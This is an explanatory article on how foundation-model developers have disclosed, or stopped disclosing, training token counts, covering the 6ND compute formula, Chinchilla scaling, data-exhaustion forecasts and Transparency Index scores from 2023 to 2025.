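# Training data size disclosure by foundation model developers, from GPT-3 to 2026

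## What a token count measures and why forecasters need it

A foundation model is a large AI system with many uses that a developer trains on a broad body of data. The best-known examples are language models, such as the GPT series from the American company OpenAI. Developers measure the size of the training data in tokens, and for some years they routinely published the number. OpenAI disclosed it for GPT-3 in 2020 but not for GPT-4 in 2023, and several other leading developers stopped publishing it around the same time. The change matters most to people who forecast AI progress, because they use the token count at several points in their calculations.

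### Tokens collected and tokens processed

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before training. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) gives a figure of about 0.8 words per token in large samples of English. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that determine its output. Forecasters write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of tokens the model processes in training, and C for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

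D is easy to confuse with dataset size, which is the number of tokens in the collected text, counting each copy once however often the model trains on it. Our World in Data (2026) defines training data size this way. D includes every repeat and excludes text the developer collected but never used. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives enough information to calculate both figures for GPT-3.

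| Source | Share of training mix | Tokens collected | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The sources add up to 499 billion tokens, and OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion. OpenAI drew more heavily on the sources it considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. The figures in the last column imply that the model was trained on roughly 240 billion distinct tokens. The amount of data that went into GPT-3 can therefore defensibly be given as 499, 300 or 240 billion tokens, depending on what is being counted.

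Comparing counts across developers is harder still. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that common tokenizers produce between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte of text, so a terabyte of plain text could come out as 200 billion tokens or as 500 billion, though they add that in practice counts for the same text do not vary greatly between common tokenizers. Cleaning also changes the count. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) put WebText2 at 22.9 billion tokens, and four months later the GPT-3 paper put it at 19 billion. Brown and colleagues had removed near-duplicate documents across all their sources, which may account for the difference.

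Repeated and synthetic tokens count the same as new human writing, but they differ in training value. A model learns less from a second pass over a text than from new text, and still less from later passes. Synthetic data, which is text generated by another model, has worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers, but Villalobos and colleagues found the evidence mixed elsewhere. A developer would report the same ten trillion tokens for a dataset of new human writing, one that includes four passes over the same books, and one that is half synthetic.

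### From tokens to compute

For a dense language model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, a short formula connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the computer runs a token forward through the model, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter per token. To learn from the error, the computer then works backward, calculating how the error depends on the parameters and how it depends on the intermediate results inside the model. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4 more.

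For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³, since they start from the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters. For Llama 2 70B, which the American company Meta released in 2023, N is 70 billion and D is 2 trillion:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, lists 8.1 × 10²³ for it.

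The 6ND formula omits some computation, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it. Brown and colleagues put attention at under 10% of the total for the models they examined. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times 6ND. The omitted terms make up a larger share of the computation in small models, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) explains, but they matter little for the large models discussed here.

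C is proportional to D, so if D is too high by half, C is too high by half. Using the 499 billion tokens collected for GPT-3 as D gives 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is two-thirds too much even though the arithmetic is correct. Even careful databases show signs of similar errors. Epoch AI lists 2.0 trillion datapoints for Llama 2 70B and 1.5 trillion for Llama 2 7B, yet the compute on the 7B row, 8.4 × 10²², is exactly what 2 trillion tokens would give. Most likely, the 70B row counts tokens and the 7B row counts words, at three-quarters of a word per token. GPT-3's entry of 370 billion fits the same conversion from 499 billion tokens.

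Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the formula must be the number of parameters active for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, 6ND gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch AI's database. Using all 235 billion would give a figure more than ten times as high. If a developer publishes only the total parameter count of such a model, outsiders therefore can't calculate its training compute with this formula, even if they know D.

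### The Chinchilla scaling law

Compute measures how much work went into a model, but the model's likely quality depends on how the developer divided that work between parameters and tokens. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the tokens. Over the next two years, large models grew to 280 and 530 billion parameters, while their training tokens stayed near 300 billion.

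Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. One of their three methods of analysis was to fit a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself. The N term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the D term is the penalty for a limited amount of training. The constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

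A fixed budget C fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The best split minimises the sum of the two penalties. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this at full scale, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

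The 20-to-1 rule has held up, but the published constants have not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading positions and colours out of a figure in the original paper, and refitted the formula. They got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Chinchilla and the other two methods in the same paper. The corrected constants imply about 20. The original team confirmed that one cause was a software setting that stopped the fitting procedure too early. Another was that the paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new constants are also very uncertain (the standard error on 2085 is 1293), though the exponents are much more precise. For Gopher's compute budget,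 the corrected formula gives an ideal model of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla.

Multiplying N by 20 is not a reliable way to estimate D, because developers do not follow the rule that closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve a model to millions of users has reason to prefer a smaller one, which is cheaper to run, and to make up for its size by "overtraining" it on far more tokens. Three models with the same N show how far apart the results can be. The token count for Llama 3 comes from *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), and the last column applies the corrected constants, which strictly hold only for DeepMind's own data and tokenizer.

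| Model, each with 70 billion parameters | D | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) | Data penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.075 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 0.066 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.032 |

All three models had 70 billion parameters, so parameter count alone can't distinguish the first from the third, which took more than ten times the compute. The ratio of tokens to parameters varies even more across other models. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, while Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B was trained at nearly 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

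### Three forecasts that depend on D

Forecasters use training compute as their main measure of how fast AI developers are scaling up. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. It also uses estimates of this kind to project that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

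Each point on such a trend needs a value of C, which developers often do not state. Epoch AI's database guide, *Estimation*, describes two main ways to calculate it. One is to multiply out 6ND. The other is to multiply the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached, typically 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers 6ND where the inputs exist, because the hardware method usually involves guessing that fraction. The two methods can agree closely. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the Epoch AI table *Compute-intensive models* lists both 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion and the figure Meta stated, and both come to 3.8 × 10²⁵.

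Estimates become much less certain when inputs are missing. Epoch AI treats an estimate based on fully reported details as accurate to within a factor of 3. For an estimate based almost entirely on guesses, such as the one for GPT-4, the range widens to a factor of 31. On a trend that rises fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 2 in D shifts a model's place by about five months, and an error of a factor of 31 shifts it by more than two years.

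For the second forecast, of performance, a forecaster puts the N and D of a planned run into the loss formula to get the expected loss. Errors in D matter less here because the exponent damps them. Halving D raises the data penalty by only 29%. But the loss differences that interest forecasters are also small. For Chinchilla, that 29% adds 0.022 to the loss, and the formula puts the whole gap between Gopher and Chinchilla at 0.026. A factor-of-2 error in D can therefore hide most of the predicted gain from what was a major advance in 2022. The formula can also extrapolate poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to smaller runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' series and found that it predicted the larger ones poorly, with errors that grew with the gap in compute.

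The third forecast is the date by which developers will have used up the public text that humans have written. It depends more on dataset size than on D, because training on the same book twice doesn't use up any new text. Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the supply, using Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web. At about 250 billion pages, with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10–40% of this is good enough to train on after deduplication, and that repeated passes can increase its effective size up to fivefold. In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the resulting effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

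"Will we run out of data?" projects when training sets will be as large as the stock of public human text, estimated at about 300 trillion tokens. It averages two projections of training set size. One extends the historical growth of 2.4-fold a year across some 80 language models. The other derives size from expected compute, assuming the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The median date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A rough check gives nearly the same date, since Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and growth of 2.4-fold a year would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. If developers overtrain models at five times the Chinchilla ratio, the date moves forward to 2027.

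The reliability of this date is debatable. The 2022 version of the paper projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The estimate changed because other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, and that models tolerate several passes over the same text. The growth rate is also unsettled. Epoch AI now estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would cut the three and a half years in the rough check to a little over two. The demand estimate also lacks reported dataset sizes for the largest models. Villalobos and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, whose developers report no dataset size, and assumed that each had used about 13 trillion tokens, which is what the 20-to-1 rule gives for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developers had used the same compute but ten times as many tokens per parameter,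 the figure would be about 41 trillion.

Epoch AI has since become less worried about the limit on human text. *AI in 2030*, which it published in September 2025, considers training runs with 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. It concludes that finding data for them may be hard, but that synthetic data and non-text material such as images and video should make the problem surmountable. If that is right, a token count alone will become less useful for estimating how much human text is left, because a developer could report 300 trillion tokens, most of them machine-made, with much of the web still unused.

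## From GPT-3's published counts to GPT-4's silence and Llama 2's 2 trillion

Between 2020 and early 2023, papers about large language models usually stated both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, even when the developer did not release the model's weights. Of the five models below, LLaMA is the only one whose developer released the weights to outside researchers.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) |
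|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion |

The PaLM figures appear in *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), by Google researchers, repeats the figure of 780 billion tokens and adds that training went through the text exactly once, so the size of PaLM's dataset equals the number of tokens it was trained on. Gopher was trained on only a fraction of its dataset. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind listed six sources, ranging from 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia to 676 billion of news, which add up to 2.35 trillion tokens.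 Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 12.8% of that total.

OpenAI seems to have stopped disclosing the size of its training data before GPT-4. According to CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023), the last count the company had shared was GPT-3's. That leaves out GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its launch in November 2022.

Published counts could also conflict, even when the developer was considered open. For Google's LaMDA, a model with 137 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues list 168 billion training tokens, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion. Those figures imply training compute of 1.4 × 10²³ and 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourfold difference.

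Readers could learn little about the text from a published count. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) complained that most existing models relied on data that was private or poorly documented, with labels such as "Books – 2TB". GPT-3's source table has the same weakness, since Brown and colleagues described the 67 billion tokens of Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora".

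### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out details of the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar", which covers the token count without naming it. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It also said it planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

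OpenAI did disclose a little about GPT-4's training data. It used public text, such as internet data, and text licensed from other companies. OpenAI also admitted that it had deliberately included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a large set of test tasks. Both inclusions are relevant to test scores.

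OpenAI also kept the scale of GPT-4's training out of its graphs. Its researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But they plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers can't recover a figure in FLOP.

The next day Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to the Verge reporter James Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build and that many other companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition, but expected that to change as models became capable of great harm. OpenAI had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. When asked about the reversal, Sutskever said, "Flat out,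 we were wrong." When Vincent asked whether copyright liability was a motive, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters.

Critics replied mostly on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that users need to know what a model learned from in order to judge where it will fail, much as one wouldn't trust a self-driving car trained without snow. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but called the nondisclosure a "bad precedent" that would leave outside researchers unable to propose fixes. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but that a company shouldn't decide the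 matter alone. Later that year, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, objected that such reasons do not cancel the enormous risks the companies themselves openly acknowledge.

### What a rival or a misuser could learn from D

Both sides were arguing about several facts, of which the token count was only one, and on its own it reveals little. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. A rival who knew only the token count could not have told the largest model from the smallest, although the largest used about 1,400 times as much compute.

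The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter doesn't help either. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* gives 2.46 trillion tokens for OLMo-7B, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The ratio would imply that the model has 123 billion parameters instead of 7 billion.

A token count is much more useful alongside the parameter count or training compute, because C ≈ 6ND lets readers estimate any one of compute (C), parameters (N) and tokens (D) from the other two. DeepMind had needed hundreds of training runs to work out the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Had OpenAI published both N and D for GPT-4, its rivals could have calculated the ratio OpenAI had chosen without running the experiments themselves.

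A breakdown by source can reveal even more. LLaMA scored a few points below Chinchilla and PaLM on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and Touvron and colleagues suspected that it had trained on too few books. They had used 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the competing models had trained on up to 2 terabytes of books. Meta could make this comparison because its rivals had disclosed what they used.

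Competitors would have learned something from GPT-4's token count (D) alone. The largest count in the table above is 1.4 trillion. If the 13 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues assumed for GPT-4 is about right, competitors would have learned that OpenAI had found or reused about nine times as much text and thought it worth the compute. They could have planned their own data collection around that, but they would not have learned the sources, the filters or the share of repeated text. Competition is therefore a reason to withhold the token count, but a much weaker one than for withholding the data mix, or N and D together.

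The safety argument is hard to apply to a count of training data. People who misuse GPT-4 do it by writing prompts, and knowing how much text it was trained on doesn't help them. A group that wanted to build a similar model would still need chips, engineers and text, and the count would give it only a rough idea of how much text. DeepMind had published a rule for estimating that amount a year earlier. Sutskever's warning was about open-sourcing powerful models, which is a much bigger step than publishing a count. One could argue for secrecy on the grounds that anything that helps rivals catch up makes AI development more dangerous, which would make the safety reason only as strong as the competition reason.

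The critics' argument doesn't apply well to token counts either. Schmidt wanted to know what kinds of text GPT-4 had learned from, which a token count would not have shown. The missing count mainly hurt forecasters, who had to guess. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated about 28 trillion tokens from an assumed model size, more than twice the figure that Villalobos and colleagues later used.

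### PaLM 2 and Claude 2

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023 without giving a training token count. Google said the model was smaller than PaLM but performed better because of a technique it called "compute-optimal scaling". It also said that it had filtered out duplicate documents and shared an analysis of how the training data represents people.

Within a week, CNBC published figures from internal Google documents. According to these, PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for PaLM. Google declined to comment. CNBC reported that Google and OpenAI both cited competition as the reason for their silence, and that El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, had resigned in February over Google's lack of transparency.

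If the leaked numbers are right, training compute rose from about 2.5 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An outsider who knew only that the model had shrunk might have guessed that compute had fallen. A rival who knew only D, 3.6 trillion tokens, and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would have estimated 180 billion parameters and 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each about half the value implied by the leak.

The 3.6 trillion figure for PaLM 2 is somewhat uncertain because it comes from one news outlet's reading of unpublished documents. The same documents reportedly put LaMDA at 1.5 trillion tokens, more than twice the higher of the two figures in the research papers. The documents' figure may be the amount of text Google had collected, and the papers' figures the amount the model processed. In that case, the PaLM 2 figure could also be a dataset size.

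Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 with a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limitations. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing* called the company a longstanding advocate of model cards, listed training data among the things they cover, and gave the Claude 2 card as its example. But Bommasani and colleagues searched for public information on each developer's data and gave Claude 2 no points on any of their data questions. Anthropic still describes its data by type, and calls the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other sources such as synthetic data.

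### Llama 2: a number without a recipe

In July 2023, by contrast, *Llama 2* reported that Meta had trained models of 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens each, about 40% more than the larger LLaMA models had used. Meta said it chose this amount as a good balance of performance and cost. It also published the loss curves, which showed no sign of levelling off by the end of training.

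Meta was much vaguer about the text itself than it had been five months earlier. For the first LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues had listed seven sources, with each one's share of the mix, size on disk and number of passes during training. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 67%, for example, and two named book collections 4.5%. *Llama 2* has a table comparing the two generations, which describes the new training data only as "A new mix of publicly available online data". Meta added that the mix contained nothing from its own products or services, that it had tried to remove sites known to hold a lot of personal information, and that it had drawn more heavily on the most factual sources.

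Forecasters know how many tokens Llama 2 processed in training (D), but they can't calculate the size of its dataset because Meta did not state how much extra weight it gave to the factual sources. For the first LLaMA, they can estimate from the shares and passes that Meta had collected about 1.3 trillion tokens, slightly less than the 1.4 trillion the model processed. Meta's researchers also described Llama 2's 40% increase both as a larger corpus and as more training tokens, as if the two were the same.

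Meta gave away little by publishing the number of tokens used to train Llama 2, because rivals could have estimated it from other information Meta released. Anyone could download the largest model, so its parameter count, 70 billion, was public. Meta had also reported that training this model took 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, as part of an estimate of carbon emissions. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At the usual 30–50% of that speed, the chips would have processed between 1.4 and 2.3 trillion tokens in that time. OpenAI had released neither the parameter count nor the computing time for GPT-4.

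Other developers of open-weight models have also published a total without the mix. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) sought details of the training data for six models. It found totals of 18 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 8 trillion for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but no proportions for either. Google released Gemma 2 a year after declining to comment on PaLM 2's token count.

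## How the Transparency Index scored data size, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the closest thing to a regular survey of which developers still disclose the size of their training data. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT published it in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. For each edition, they choose one flagship model from each of 10 to 14 developers and ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what the developer has made public. The questions cover the resources used to build the model (the "upstream" domain, which includes data and computing power), the model itself, and its use after release. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle disagreements by discussion, and the company can then contest the result.

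### What earns the point

One of the index's 100 questions is whether the developer discloses the size of the data used to build the model. *IBM* (2024), one of the company reports that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes with the index, gives the standard for the first two editions. The developer must use suitable units, such as bytes, words, tokens or images, and give a separate figure for each modality (text, images, audio and so on). One significant figure is precise enough, and the developer doesn't have to split the total by training phase.

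The wording changed slightly for 2025. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* no longer mentions phases, and adds that the figure should cover only data used to build the model, not data the developer acquired but never used, or kept back for testing. For GPT-3, that would rule out the 499 billion tokens OpenAI collected. It would still allow either the 300 billion tokens the model processed or the roughly 240 billion distinct tokens among them, so forecasters can't assume that a figure is D because it earned the point.

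The index requires little precision. A developer that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens could report 1 trillion, and anyone who used that figure in the 6ND formula would underestimate training compute by 29%. On a trend that rises fivefold a year, that error equals only two or three months of growth, and it is small next to the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its GPT-4 estimate.

IBM's 2025 answer shows how useful a good disclosure can be. IBM said that it had trained its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model on 12 trillion tokens, which gives:

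6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP

IBM separately reported 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP, which it calculated by multiplying 832,102 chip-hours by its measured speed per chip. The two figures differ by less than 2%. IBM trained on 1,500 tokens per parameter, 75 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The point is for disclosure, however, and a disclosed number can be wrong. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) repeats a statement from Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, that it had trained on 1,024 A100 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days is 1.82 million chip-hours. The larger total is probably right, because Writer also reported 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The chips would have had to run at about 80% of their top speed to do that much computation in 910,000 chip-hours, but only at a more ordinary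 40% to do it in 1.82 million.

### October 2023 and May 2024

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information on ten flagship models. At most four could have earned the data size point: Meta's Llama 2, Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 2, Cohere's Command, and BLOOMZ, a language model from an open collaboration that the index credits to Hugging Face. Of the other six, Claude 2, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2, Inflection-1 and Amazon's Titan Text scored zero on all ten data questions, and OpenAI and Google had published no size for GPT-4 or PaLM 2.

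Estimating training compute with the formula 6ND requires the model's parameter count (N) as well as the number of training tokens (D). Stanford CRFM found that only two of the ten developers disclosed model size. These were Meta and Hugging Face, the only two with full marks on the group of questions that includes model size. Forecasters could therefore calculate 6ND from disclosed figures for at most two of the ten flagship models.

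For the second edition, the researchers kept the same questions and standards but asked the companies to fill in reports themselves, and 14 of the 19 they contacted agreed. The mean score rose from 37 to 58, but much of the rise came from information that companies released through these reports. The new information covered an average of 16.6 questions per company and was worth 14.2 points.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, was among the companies that disclosed a data size for the first time, reporting 1.2 trillion tokens for Jurassic-2. The same model had scored nothing on data seven months earlier. AI21 Labs also reported 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and the two figures imply a model of about 83 billion parameters. IBM, new to the index, earned the data size point with 2.5 trillion tokens, a figure it had already published. StarCoder, a programming model that Hugging Face and the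 software company ServiceNow developed with outside researchers, earned every upstream point, including the one for data size. OpenAI still did not disclose a data size for GPT-4, and its only new disclosure concerned the detection of machine-generated content. Amazon and Google scored nothing on any data question.

The average score on the ten data questions rose from 20% to 34%, but only three of the eight developers in both editions improved: AI21 Labs gained 60 percentage points, Hugging Face 40 and Anthropic 10. Google lost 20, and the other four did not change. The model being scored also changed for Hugging Face, from BLOOMZ to StarCoder, and for Google, from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Only the StarCoder group scored points on the questions about who created the data, its copyright status, its licences or the personal information in it.

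### December 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies, and five earned the point for data size: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Alibaba had reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, three times IBM's figure. The eight that did not earn the point were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, xAI, AI21 Labs, Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney.

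Size was still the data property that developers disclosed most often. The 2025 edition has five questions on data properties: size, mix of languages, mix of subject areas, outside access, and whether an outsider could rebuild the dataset. The 13 companies earned ten of the 65 possible points on these questions, five of them for size. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored only on size. All three published a total but not the composition of the data, as Meta had done with Llama 2.

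Meta kept publishing its token count even as it disclosed less about other things. Its overall score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and it released no technical report for Llama 4. But as with Llama 2, anyone could download the weights, and Meta stated the computing time (7.38 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips), so keeping the token count secret would have protected little.

By contrast, AI21 Labs released the weights of its new flagship, Jamba 1.6, but disclosed no data size and stopped reporting training compute. It still scored 92% on the questions about how it acquired its data. Meta and Alibaba do the reverse and are open about the amount of data but not its sources.

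Whether a developer releases its weights is the best predictor of whether it discloses its data size. Four of the five developers with open-weight flagship models earned the point for data size. Of the eight with closed flagships, only Writer did. The pattern was similar in 2023, when at most one of the seven closed developers could have earned the point.

### Copyright, competition and the example of IBM

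Developers became more explicit over time about why they withheld information. In 2025, Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons. It cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted text for a developer to collect, as a reason to withhold information about training data. It also argued that FLOP and parameter counts, combined with architecture details and a data summary, could help competitors and bad actors work out its methods.

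Google's worry about combinations of numbers is reasonable up to a point, because anyone who knows two of training compute, parameter count and data size can estimate the third. That is a reason to withhold at least two of them, but Google withholds all three. Data poisoning is a poor reason to withhold a token count, because an attacker would want to know which websites a developer collects from, and the count doesn't reveal that.

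Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. But the risk of lawsuits, too, better explains why companies don't disclose their data sources than why they don't disclose data size. A plaintiff has to show that a developer used particular works, and a figure such as 12 trillion tokens is no evidence of that. A very large total might suggest that the developer had gone well beyond licensed text, but OpenAI and Anthropic already say that they train on public internet data.

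In 2024 some companies also told Bommasani and colleagues that they lacked the information a question asked for, or that clearing it with lawyers, engineers and executives took too much work. The work of clearance could explain why a developer doesn't disclose a token count. A lack of information is a much less plausible reason, because a developer has to know roughly how many tokens it will process to plan a training run.

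Wan and colleagues doubt that outside pressures are the main explanation, because companies in the same industry behave so differently, and conclude that a company's own choices matter a great deal. In 2025, IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can answer every upstream question, including those on licensed data and cost.

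IBM's example is weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing. IBM's model took less compute to train than Llama 2 70B did two years earlier, and IBM put the total cost of building it at about $10 million, so a rival at the frontier would have little to learn from it. IBM also sells to businesses, advertises "enterprise-grade trust" and blocks websites known for pirated material, so it has more to gain from openness about its data and probably less to fear from a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues point out that the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies.

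Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek make a better comparison because they compete much more directly with the leading closed developers. They disclosed their data sizes, so competition doesn't force every large developer to keep the number secret. But they had also released their weights, so they had less to protect by keeping the number secret than the closed developers do.

### Whether disclosure declined

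The index's overall mean rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 41, a drop that Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. For data size, at most 4 of 10 developers (40%) received credit in 2023, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) in 2025. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because with so few developers, one company's decision changes the rate by 8 to 10 percentage points.

The developers that disclosed a size were also mostly different in 2023 and 2025. Of the four developers that could have scored in 2023, only Meta was in the 2025 edition, and the other four developers that scored in 2025 were not in the 2023 edition. A better test is to follow the six companies that appear in every edition.

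| Developer | 2023 flagship | Data size disclosed | 2025 flagship | Data size disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 | Yes | Llama 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | No | o3 | No |
| Google | PaLM 2 | No | Gemini 2.5 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | No | Claude 4 | No |
| Amazon | Titan Text | No | Nova Premier | No |
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | No | Jamba 1.6 | No |

Data size disclosure was the same in the third edition as in the first. AI21 Labs disclosed its data size in 2024 but had stopped by the third edition. Wan and colleagues correctly count this as a regression, though it only returned the company to its position in the first edition.

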